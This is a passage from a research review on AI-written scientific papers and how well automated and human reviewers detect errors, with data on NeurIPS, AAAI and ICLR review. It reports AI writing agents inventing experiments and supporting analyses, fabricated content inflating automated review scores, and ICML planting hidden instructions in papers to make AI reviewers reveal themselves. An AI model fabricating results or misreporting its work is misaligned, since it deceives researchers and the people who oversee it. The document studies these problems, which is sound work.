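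Miyai and colleagues tried two ways to stop their writing agent from inventing experiments. They told it not to make up data or results when a reviewer asked for something it didn't have, and they gave it structured summaries of the real experiments, with the settings and outcome of each one. The summaries were particularly important because the agent tended to ignore the prohibition unless it also had enough correct information to write about.

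More specific controls helped with other errors. The team had software turn the results of the ablation studies directly into tables, which greatly reduced copying mistakes. They also made the agent take its references from a file of verified publications. None of the three released papers cited a nonexistent publication, although some cited real ones where they weren't relevant. The agent had usually seen only the abstracts of newly added publications, which often aren't enough to judge whether a citation fits.

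When the researchers compared the three released papers with the code and results, they found that at least two still described extra experiments that had never taken place. These were in the supporting analyses, where a reader is less likely to notice them than in the main results. One paper also described a processing step that was in the code but that the experiments never used. Miyai and colleagues did not publish fabrication rates from before and after their changes, so it isn't clear how much the changes helped. They concluded that a person still has to check every paper.

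Post-hoc selection should be easier to prevent, because a developer can withhold the test scores until the system has made its final choice. This would not stop a system from replacing a dataset or inventing an experiment, so Luo and colleagues also recommend that developers keep complete logs and check their own systems. In their tests, an automated auditor was much better at finding these errors when it had the logs and code as well as the paper.

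## Can automated reviewers tell sound papers from unsound ones?

Automated reviewers can read thousands of papers in a day for less than a dollar per paper, so a conference could run one on every submission. Developers also use them to evaluate their AI scientist systems. Most automated reviewers, like human reviewers, get only the manuscript. How well they perform depends on what they are tested against, which may be the conference's decision, the opinion of people who read the reviews, or an error that someone deliberately put in the paper.

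### Predicting acceptance decisions

The AI Scientist's automated reviewer imitates a conference committee. A language model reviews the paper five times under the NeurIPS guidelines. Each review scores the paper's soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality, gives a confidence rating, lists strengths and weaknesses, and makes a recommendation. The model then acts as area chair, reading the five reviews and deciding whether to accept the paper.

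Lu and colleagues tested this reviewer on ICLR papers and counted its verdict as right if it matched the conference's decision. Some papers were from 2017 to 2024, so the model could have learned about them and their outcomes in training. The rest were from 2025, after its training data ended. The human figures come from the NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same papers.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
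|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

On the 2025 papers, the automated reviewer's balanced accuracy equals the human figure, and Lu and colleagues describe its performance as comparable with that of people. But it tends to make the opposite mistakes. The human committee rejected 83% of the papers it should have rejected and accepted only 48% of those it should have accepted, while the automated reviewer correctly rejected only 48% and correctly accepted 83%. Balanced accuracy doesn't show this difference because it gives both kinds of error the same weight.

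Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers and should accept 320 of them, matching ICLR's 2025 acceptance rate of 32%. A committee with the human error rates would accept about 270, 43% of them wrongly. The automated reviewer would accept about 620, 57% of them wrongly. It would rarely reject a good paper, but it would do a poor job of keeping out bad ones.

Lu and colleagues also report that the automated reviewer scored higher than human reviewers on F1, 0.67 to 0.49. F1 combines the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance with the share of deserving papers that were accepted. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that accepted every paper in the 2025 sample would score 0.61, given that the conference had accepted about 44% of them. The human score also comes from a different set of papers, and F1 changes with the proportion of good papers in the set.

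A larger problem is that these figures measure agreement with the conference, not soundness. If ICLR accepted a paper and an automated reviewer rejected it for a real flaw, the rejection would count as an error. The false positive rate of 0.52 therefore doesn't measure the share of unsound papers that the reviewer accepts, which could be higher or lower than 52%.

### Rising scores for newer models

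Lu and colleagues then used the automated reviewer to compare papers that The AI Scientist had written with different language models, from GPT-4 to models released in 2025. Papers written with newer models got higher scores, and the model's release date accounted for about half of the variation. Scores also rose when the system ran more experiments per paper. Lu and colleagues concluded that better models produce better papers and that future versions of the system will be substantially more capable.

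The reviewer's leniency doesn't undermine this trend, because scores would still rise if every paper got one point too many. But a newer model can earn a higher score without running a better experiment, by writing more clearly, adding more convincing caveats or describing more supporting analyses. Even invented analyses can raise the score, as they did during the development of Jr. AI Scientist. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which rewording papers changed their AI review scores without changing the reported content.

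The rising scores are therefore good evidence that apparent soundness has improved. Actual soundness may well have improved too, since newer models are better programmers. To check, someone would have to audit the code behind papers from each generation of models and see whether the error rate fell. The audits by Zhang, Meng and their colleagues don't show whether it did, because they compared agents and systems running on models of roughly the same age.

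Leniency does affect another of Lu and colleagues' claims, that papers by recent models approach the borderline for acceptance at a workshop. That claim depends on the absolute level of the scores, which came from the same automated reviewer. The only human check was the ICLR workshop experiment, in which one of three hand-picked papers passed.

### Differences in strictness

At Agents4Science, the conference for AI-led papers, scores depended heavily on which model did the reviewing. Bianchi and colleagues report that three automated reviewers with identical instructions gave average scores of 2.30 (GPT-5), 3.0 (Claude Sonnet 4) and 4.23 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) on a scale from 1 to 6. Gemini's average was above the score of 4 needed for a human review, and GPT-5's was far below it.

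The organisers tested the AI reviewers on ICLR papers from 2022 and 2025 and revised the instructions to increase the correlation between the AI and human scores. But correlation measures only whether two reviewers' scores rise and fall together, so adding two points to every score an AI reviewer gave wouldn't change its correlation with the human scores. Even by this measure, the three models agreed only moderately with one another. Their average correlation was 0.48, so one model's scores could account for about a quarter of the variation in another's.

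For the 79 papers that reached human experts, GPT-5's scores differed from the human score by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. These papers reached the experts because the models had scored them highly, so the sample probably contains unusually many that the models overrated. That makes Gemini look somewhat worse than it would on all submissions. Still, 2.73 points is a large gap on a scale where the biggest possible difference is 5.

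Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless". The paper's human reviewer suspected that the authors had either not finished their experiments or reported only the favourable ones. Other automated reviews were more useful. All three models found that one paper's abstract contradicted its contents, including on which gene best predicted a disease's course. In another paper, a model found a statistic reported as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in the table. A language model can find contradictions like these by comparing one passage of a manuscript with another.

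The first version of The AI Scientist's reviewer was too strict rather than too lenient. Beel and colleagues tried it on ten human-written papers, five that conferences had accepted and five that they had rejected. It rejected nine of them, and the only one it recommended was a paper that people had turned down. (Beel and colleagues also say that four of the nine rejected papers had been accepted by people. The two statements don't fit together, but under either one the reviewer agreed with people about as often as a coin would.)

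This reviewer also rejected all seven manuscripts that the system had written for Beel and colleagues, but it found none of the problems that they considered most serious. It fairly criticized the experiments for using a single small dataset, but overlooked missing sections, repeated text and flawed results. This was partly because it worked from extracted text and could not interpret figures or tables. A reviewer that rejects nearly everything will reject most bad papers even if it doesn't understand what is wrong with them.

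### A trial at a large conference

The best case for automated review comes from tests that leave the decision to people. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference gave one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review. The system produced all the reviews in under 24 hours. It gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers.

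The system examined each paper in five stages: story (how the paper frames the problem), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the evaluations and mathematics, and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. Another program checked the finished reviews, and people inspected the ones it flagged.

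Authors, reviewers and chairs could fill in a questionnaire about each review they had seen. Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human ones on six of nine criteria, including thoroughness and raising points the respondent hadn't considered. Their biggest lead (0.67 points) was for identifying technical errors. They did worse on the other three criteria, which were dwelling on minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

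Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among reviewers and chairs, 46.6% said the AI review raised concerns that a person would have had trouble spotting, and 49.4% said it missed things that a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their view of the paper.

The survey results are encouraging, but they only show how satisfied respondents were. Responding was voluntary, everyone knew which reviews came from AI, and authors were more enthusiastic than the people judging the papers. Respondents could credit a review for finding an error only if they recognised that it was one. If neither the AI nor the human reviewers noticed a fabricated table, the survey would not show it.

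In written comments, respondents most often complained that the AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty, significance and impact. They also complained about nitpicking and excessive length. Some worried that authors would start writing for the AI reviewer.

### Finding planted errors

A better way to test error detection is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer finds. Biswas and colleagues had a language model insert errors into papers from AAAI's 2025 conference, one at a time, producing 783 altered papers. They compared the full system with a simpler reviewer that used a single prompt. Another language model judged whether each review had identified the planted error.

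| Type of error | Papers | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The full system did better on every type, though it still missed more than a third of the errors. It detected some errors but left them out of the final review. For example, the stage that examined significance found 53% of significance errors, but the final review included only 45%. Biswas and colleagues did not run the system on unaltered papers to measure false alarms, so a reviewer that criticised everything could also have scored well.

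Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all newer than the models' training data. There were four types of error, each with subtle, clear and blatant versions. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal place of a number in the abstract, while a blatant one might make a set of percentages add up to more than 100. A blatant citation error reversed the conclusion of the cited work. The "general" type ranged from typos to an abstract that contradicted the paper.

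They tested twelve reviewer systems, including their own, Skepthical. It checks mathematics with algebra software, recalculates numbers with code and retrieves the cited papers to see whether they support the claims. Other systems used a single language model, given either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions. The table shows the share of errors that each of eight of the systems found.

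| Reviewer | Citations (ML) | Numbers (ML) | Mathematics (ML) | General (ML) | All, machine learning | All, astrophysics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 58% | 91% | 91% | 84% | 81% | 61% |
| Skepthical | 53% | 91% | 78% | 84% | 77% | 71% |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 60% | 87% | 71% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 58% | 84% | 78% | 69% | 72% | 53% |
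| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 29% | 80% | 78% | 69% | 64% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 13% | 56% | 40% | 67% | 44% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 0% | 4% | 11% | 29% | 11% | 12% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 4% | 2% | 1% |

The best systems are good at this, and found between 57% and 73% of even the subtle errors. But when different models were given the same short request, the share of errors they found in the machine-learning papers ranged from 11% to 64%. Readers can therefore conclude very little from the fact that an AI reviewed a paper unless they know which AI it was and what instructions it was given.

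Claude Code, which could run programs and fetch papers in this test, found 73% of the errors in the machine-learning papers with the long instructions but only 34% with the one-sentence request. Zubeldia and colleagues examined its logs for the astrophysics papers and saw that after the short request it had only read each paper and replied. After the long instructions, it wrote 21 substantial programs to check calculations. It never retrieved a cited paper. Skepthical, which has to retrieve them, found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with Claude Code's 27%. In machine learning, retrieval gave no advantage, probably because the models had already learned much of that literature.

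OpenReviewer-8B had the most relevant training of any system in the table, about 79,000 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, but it found almost no errors. It may have learned to write like a reviewer without learning to check a paper. Its very small size could also explain the result, since another small model, designed specifically to detect errors, did about as badly. The test can't separate these two explanations.

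### False alarms

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran every system on the papers without planted errors. Their "false-positive rate" is the share of a reviewer's criticisms that were clearly false, not the share of bad papers it accepted. This rate was below 10% for most systems. Among the systems built on leading models, however, 30% of mathematical criticisms were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A human reviewer would thus be right to doubt an AI-written objection to an equation in a machine-learning paper.

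Skepthical's low rates of 2.8% and 4.0% are hard to interpret. The team used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which mathematical criticisms were false, so the system was partly evaluating itself. Language models made most of the other judgments, and a person checked the scoring of planted errors for only one paper.

Skepthical made 99 criticisms of the 15 unaltered machine-learning papers, or between six and seven per paper, and the judges found only about four clearly false. The others were either real problems or debatable ones. Since ordinary papers contain so many faults, a justified criticism isn't enough to distinguish unsound papers from sound ones. Someone must still decide which faults affect the conclusions, and respondents at AAAI thought the AI reviews were weak at this.

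### Errors that leave no contradiction

A planted error usually conflicts with something the reviewer can check, such as another sentence, a calculation or a cited paper, and so do some errors in AI-written papers. A good automated reviewer might well have noticed that the workshop paper on compositional regularisation misdescribed its chart of the attention version. But it could not have learned from the manuscript that the code penalised the wrong part of the network.

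Detection rates of 70% or 80% for planted errors therefore don't apply to errors visible only in the code or logs. Zubeldia and colleagues don't claim that they do, and they also exclude missing controls and inadequate experiments because these are hard to score objectively. Stronger models will probably find more of the contradictions in a manuscript, but a made-up table whose numbers all agree contains no contradictions to find.

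According to Liu and colleagues, AI reviewers have given acceptance-level scores to wholly fabricated papers, sometimes after raising concerns about their integrity. A conference that looked only at the scores would miss those warnings. AAAI's decision to publish comments without scores avoids this if someone reads the comments and acts on them.

### Judging research proposals

Reviewers also judge which research is worth doing, and current models seem much worse at this part of reviewing. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which people tended to select proposals that human assessors had rated more novel, while GPT-4o did not.

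*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether newer models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly confident, which left 92 pairs.

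The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so even this result is close to chance, and most other models did no better than guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, though, the test can't reliably rank the models.

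Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. That implies it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it, though a proposal that answers the question directly can still be a bad use of a year's work.

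The human judgments are also an unreliable standard. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The 77% comes from pairs chosen because the researchers had clear opinions about them, so people would agree less often on ordinary proposals. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More time and better tools might improve both sets of judgments.

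Models do far better when an experiment can show them whether they were right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computing time, although the estimate is uncertain (its advantage could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37 times). A reviewer with only a manuscript can't run experiments to find out whether its doubts are justified.

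## How well do human reviewers find errors?

The reviewers who approved the workshop paper on compositional regularisation missed its worst errors. That would be a special problem with AI-written papers only if reviewers usually did better on papers written by people. Medical researchers have tested how well reviewers find errors by planting some in papers, and most reviewers missed most of them. Machine-learning conferences have run large experiments on a different question, whether reviewers agree with each other.

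### Planted errors

In the 1990s, Fiona Godlee of the medical journal *BMJ* and two colleagues took a paper that a weekly medical journal had accepted and, with its authors' permission, introduced eight weaknesses. They sent the altered version to 420 of the journal's reviewers and got 221 reports back. According to the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts* (1997), the median reviewer commented on two of the eight. Nobody commented on more than five, and some reviewers noticed none.

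Godlee and her colleagues mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference. One group of reviewers didn't know they were in a study, and they did about as well as the rest, so knowing about the study doesn't seem to have made the other medical reviewers more careful. This is mildly reassuring about Sakana AI's experiment, in which reviewers knew that some papers might be AI-generated.

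In a later, larger trial at the *BMJ*, Schroter, Black and colleagues sent the same three papers to 607 reviewers over the course of the study (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, 2008). Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. They most often found biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

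These errors were in the manuscript, where a reviewer could see them, so reviewers would probably find fewer than 30% of errors like the ones in the workshop paper's code.

Scoring reviewers by the number of errors they find can also make them look worse than they are. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from one of the *BMJ* tests recalled listing three fatal flaws, calling the paper unpublishable, and offering to take a closer look if the editors wanted more. A good review that stops at three fatal flaws gets a low score. Editors most need the right verdict, and a reviewer can reach that after finding only one serious error.

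The same trial provides some support for this view. An earlier report on it, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), found that 76% of untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper, although they had found only 2.13 of its nine major errors on average. But the journal rejected most submissions, so some of those reviewers might have recommended rejection anyway. And about a quarter of the untrained reviewers did not recommend rejection.

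Journals and conferences usually ask several people to review a paper, which helps. If each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing an error, and they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is

1 − 0.7³ = 0.66

In practice, the figure will be lower for many errors, because some are hard for any reviewer to find. Three reviewers who read only the PDF are no more likely than one to notice that a log file is missing.

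Reviewers have done no better on real papers than on papers with planted errors, even though planted errors might be harder to spot. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

Automated reviewers may already be better than humans at finding errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that individual AI systems caught between 30 and 71 of them. The worst system did about as well as an average *BMJ* reviewer, although the papers and errors were different and Litvak did not measure false alarms. All the systems missed the same seven errors, each of which Litvak had created by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. This is a bad sign for AI-written papers, because the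 most important fact is sometimes one that the AI author left out, such as how many experiments it ran before choosing the best.

### Training reviewers

Schroter and colleagues also tested whether training helps. One group of reviewers attended a workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a control group got nothing. On the next paper, the trained groups found averages of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 for the control group, but they still missed about two thirds of the major errors. They were also more likely to recommend rejection. Six months later, the benefit was no longer apparent.

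*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports. The trials' results varied so much that a modest benefit remains possible.

These were mostly small interventions, and a longer course might do more. *Effectiveness of the researcher-led "Peerspectives" peer review training course* (Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues, 2026) followed 80 doctoral students through about 18 weeks of lectures and workshops, in which they reviewed real submissions to the *BMJ* with experienced mentors. Editors rated one report each student wrote before the course and one written after it, without knowing which was which. The median rating rose by half a point on a five-point scale.

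The improvement is worthwhile, but the study had no control group, so some of it may have come from practice or the passage of time. Rohmann and colleagues could not establish that the students' reports were as good as those of the journal's ordinary reviewers. They also didn't count errors, and a report can become clearer and more constructive without exposing more of a paper's mistakes.

### Two committees for the same papers

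NeurIPS has twice tested how much a decision depends on who happens to review a paper. The 2021 experiment, from which Lu and colleagues took their human error rates, repeated one from 2014. Each time, two committees independently judged about a tenth of submissions, chosen at random. The full counts come from Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

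| Outcome | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both rejected | 101 | 462 |
| Authors withdrew after seeing reviews | – | 118 |
| Total | 166 | 882 |

The committees disagreed on 25.9% of the papers in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021. That may not sound too bad, but most submissions fail, so two committees will often agree on rejection even if they decide by lottery. In 2021 each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers. If both had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on

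2 × 0.227 × (1 − 0.227) = 35.1%

of them. The real committees therefore removed only about a third of the disagreement that pure chance would produce.

Disagreement was higher for accepted papers. About half of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021 (50.6%) would have been rejected by the other. The committees agreed even less about which papers were best. One chose 29 for talks or "spotlights", the other chose 25, and only three were on both lists.

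The area chairs had marked some of the decisions behind these disagreements as ones that could go either way. If those count as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16.0%.

In the 2021 experiment, NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone found a "fatal flaw". Of the 203 papers that split the committees, the conference rejected only four for this reason. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and NeurIPS eventually accepted both papers. So most of the other disagreements were probably about how important a paper was, or how much its ordinary weaknesses mattered.

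The four rejected papers are still worrying because each had been accepted by one committee, one of them as a spotlight. Under the normal single-committee procedure, some or all could have appeared at the conference. Nobody knows how many of the 99 papers that both committees accepted had a fatal flaw that both missed.

*Peer review* (Smith, 2006) describes a similar result in psychology. Two researchers took 12 published papers, slightly changed the titles and openings, invented new authors and institutions, and sent them back to the journals that had published them. Three journals recognised the papers. Eight of the other nine papers were rejected for poor quality, although the research was the same. The obscure institutions may have counted against them.

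### Agreement and correctness

Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, warn that more agreement among reviewers would not be enough to make peer review work. Two committees that both chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly, but their decisions would be worthless. Some disagreement may even be useful, because it stops the same kind of good paper from being rejected every time.

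They also estimated how much of a reviewer's score is personal opinion. Their model splits each score into three parts:

score = paper's quality + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's personal opinion of the paper

Cortes and Lawrence split review scores into a part shared by all the reviewers of a paper and a part personal to each reviewer. After they corrected for leniency, the shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the personal part 1.27, so about half of the variation in the corrected scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share.

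Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part "objective quality", but the model only separates common judgments from individual ones and doesn't show which common judgments are right. If every reviewer admires the same convincing table, their admiration counts toward the shared part, even if the numbers in the table are made up.

As an outside check, Cortes and Lawrence counted the papers' citations over the next seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the conference's review process worked well for identifying poor papers but badly for identifying good ones.

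This seems broadly right, although accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to see. But citations measure influence rather than soundness, so even this check doesn't show how many unsound papers the reviewers let through.

### Ideas before and after the experiments

A better check is to do the research and see whether the results support the experts' opinion. Si, Hashimoto and Yang did this for research ideas on language technology in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher than ideas from other experts.

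Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. People had written 19 of the ideas, and the AI had written 24. The researchers could adjust details such as the choice of dataset, but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper. Fifty-eight expert reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10.

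| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The scores of the AI's ideas fell much more than those of the human ideas on every measure, and the differences are statistically significant. Overall, the AI's ideas went from 0.79 points ahead to 0.56 points behind. The 0.56-point gap could be due to chance, since there were only 43 projects. So the study shows that the experts had overestimated the AI's ideas, but it doesn't establish that those ideas were worse than the human ones.

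Careless work on the AI's ideas is unlikely to explain the drop. The researchers spent less time on them, 94 hours on average compared with 113, but the reviewers gave both groups almost the same marks for code quality and for following the original idea. A newer model might produce ideas that hold up better.

The experts expected the AI's ideas to be more effective than the human ones, but when someone tried them, the AI's ideas were not more effective. Even within each group, scores given before the ideas were tried were only weakly related to scores given afterward. The researchers whose preferences served as the standard in *TASTE* had the same disadvantage, because they also judged proposals without seeing how the research turned out.

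The reviewers of the finished projects received the code as well as the paper, which conference reviewers often don't. They spent an average of 52.5 minutes on each review, which is enough time to look through a small program but hardly enough to rerun the experiments.

### Invented references

Judging whether an idea will work is difficult, but reviewers often don't even check whether a cited paper exists, which takes a minute with a search engine.

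GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, searched for invented references in 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Its software flagged references it couldn't find, and its staff checked each flagged reference. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), they confirmed 100 invented references in 53 papers, or about 1.1% of those scanned. Three to five reviewers had read each of these papers. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that NeurIPS had told reviewers to flag invented material that year.

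Invented references are quickly becoming more common in language technology papers. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences and their workshops. They found at least one invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Of the 2025 papers, 154 were from EMNLP, 3.7% of that conference's total, and most of these were in the main conference or its secondary publication, Findings.

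Sakai and colleagues used software to compare the titles of cited works with several databases, then checked the 2,950 papers it flagged by hand. Only 295 contained an invented reference. The other 90% were false alarms, often because the software had misread the PDF. The true number of papers with invented references may be higher, since the search concentrated on references to ACL papers and to preprints, and the researchers gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

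Reviewers easily miss these references because most affected papers had only one or two suspicious entries among real ones. The median paper cites 39 works, so a reviewer with four such papers would have 156 references to look up, which would take more than two and a half hours at a minute each. Only someone who knows the literature well would notice a fake without searching.

Conferences have started to check for fake citations themselves. ACL (2026) ran a final check on the papers it had already accepted for its 2026 meeting and found over 100 that cited nonexistent work. Senior members of the programme committee confirmed the cases, and the conference rejected the papers, which now have to go through the normal resubmission process. ACL says its reviewers had caught many other cases earlier, but without a count of those, we can't tell what share they caught.

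An invented reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong, as the NeurIPS board told Goldman. The board suggested that an author might have given a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. Sakai and colleagues add that some errors may come from reference managers or Google Scholar, so a fake reference isn't proof that an AI wrote the paper.

Each of the 53 NeurIPS papers had at least one fake reference that several reviewers missed, although references are the easiest part of a paper to verify. The reviewers may have had a good reason not to look, since a reference in the introduction rarely affects the conclusion. But checking an experiment against its code takes hours, so reviewers probably do that no more often than they check references.

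### More papers to review

Reviewers now face far more papers than they did a decade ago. NeurIPS had 1,678 submissions in 2014 and 21,575 in 2025. Five leading AI conferences together published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). The number of reviewers has grown too, but *FLAWS* (2025), which introduces a test of error detection, notes that the supply of qualified ones remains limited. Sakai and colleagues say that conferences in their field have lowered the qualifications required of reviewers, who often have to judge many papers on unfamiliar topics. A reviewer who is late with a review may have their own submission rejected.

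This probably makes reviews worse, though the direct evidence is limited. In the 2014 data, Cortes and Lawrence found that reviews submitted after the deadline were shorter, gave higher scores and expressed less confidence. But NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, and its committees did not disagree more often. Submissions have more than doubled again since 2021, so that result is less reassuring now.

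### Reviews written by AI

Some reviewers hand the work to a chatbot. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were almost entirely AI-generated, which would be about 16,000. In a sample of 18,000 reviews of papers about language models, half by people and half by AI, the average score was 4.43 from AI and 4.13 from people. Differences in the papers could explain part of that gap, but it is consistent with other tests in which some automated reviewers were lenient.

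Scores from AI-written reviews were also less closely related to the conference's decisions than scores from human reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) examined 8,015 ICLR papers that had at least one review of each kind. For a randomly chosen pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time.

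This is weaker evidence against AI reviews than it looks. The area chairs read the human reviews before deciding, so it isn't surprising that the decisions followed them. The chairs read the AI reviews too, but may have given less weight to any that sounded machine-written. The comparison also can't show which reviews were better at finding errors.

To catch reviewers who broke its rules against using AI, ICML hid instructions in the papers it sent out, Semafor reports. They directed any AI that read a paper to include certain telltale phrases in its review. Many ICML reviewers also submit papers to the conference. The check caught about 2% of authors, and ICML rejected their papers. It would have missed anyone who removed the phrases or gave the AI their own summary of the paper, so the real share was probably higher.

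ICML also asked area chairs to grade each review from 0 to 6, using a form reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). The lowest grade is for reviews that are generic, dismissive or appear to be fully AI-generated. The higher grades are for reviews that offer useful insights, help the authors improve the paper or supply information crucial to the decision. None of the grade descriptions mentions checking the paper's claims against its code or data, so a reviewer who spent a day doing that and found nothing wrong might not get a high grade.

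With detailed instructions, the best AI models find most of the errors that researchers plant in a manuscript, a larger share than the *BMJ*'s reviewers found. They do much worse with a one-sentence request, which is what a tired reviewer using AI to write a review is more likely to give them.

If two of a paper's three reviewers use the same model, their reviews may also lose independence and amount to little more than one opinion. In the earlier example, where each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing an error, three independent reviewers would catch it 66% of the time. If two of them always noticed the same things, the figure would drop to 51%. The area chair would still see three reviews and might take their agreement as a sign that the paper was sound.

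### What peer review is for

Reviewers might fairly reply that their job is to decide whether a paper is plausible and interesting enough to deserve other researchers' attention, and that peer review wasn't designed to find errors the way these tests measure. On this view, other researchers find the mistakes over time as they try to use the results.

Smith, who edited the *BMJ* for 13 years, writes that it is "vanishingly rare" for a reviewer to ask for the raw data, repeat the analyses and check all the references. Peer review works on trust, so it sometimes catches fraud by chance, but not reliably. The *BMJ* reserved the right to ask authors for their raw data. It did so once or twice and found that reviewing the data was difficult, expensive and slow. Smith suggests that the best answer might be a quick, light review, followed by open criticism from everyone else.

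The reply fits much of the evidence. The 2014 NeurIPS committees were reasonably good at rejecting weak papers, and fatal flaws accounted for few of the disagreements in 2021. The searches by GPTZero and by Sakai and colleagues are examples of correction after publication.

But this kind of correction requires someone to check the paper, and five conferences published more than 12,000 papers in 2024. Probably only a small fraction of them will ever be checked carefully. Anyone who tries may find that the necessary files are missing, as they were for almost half of the AutoSOTA repositories.

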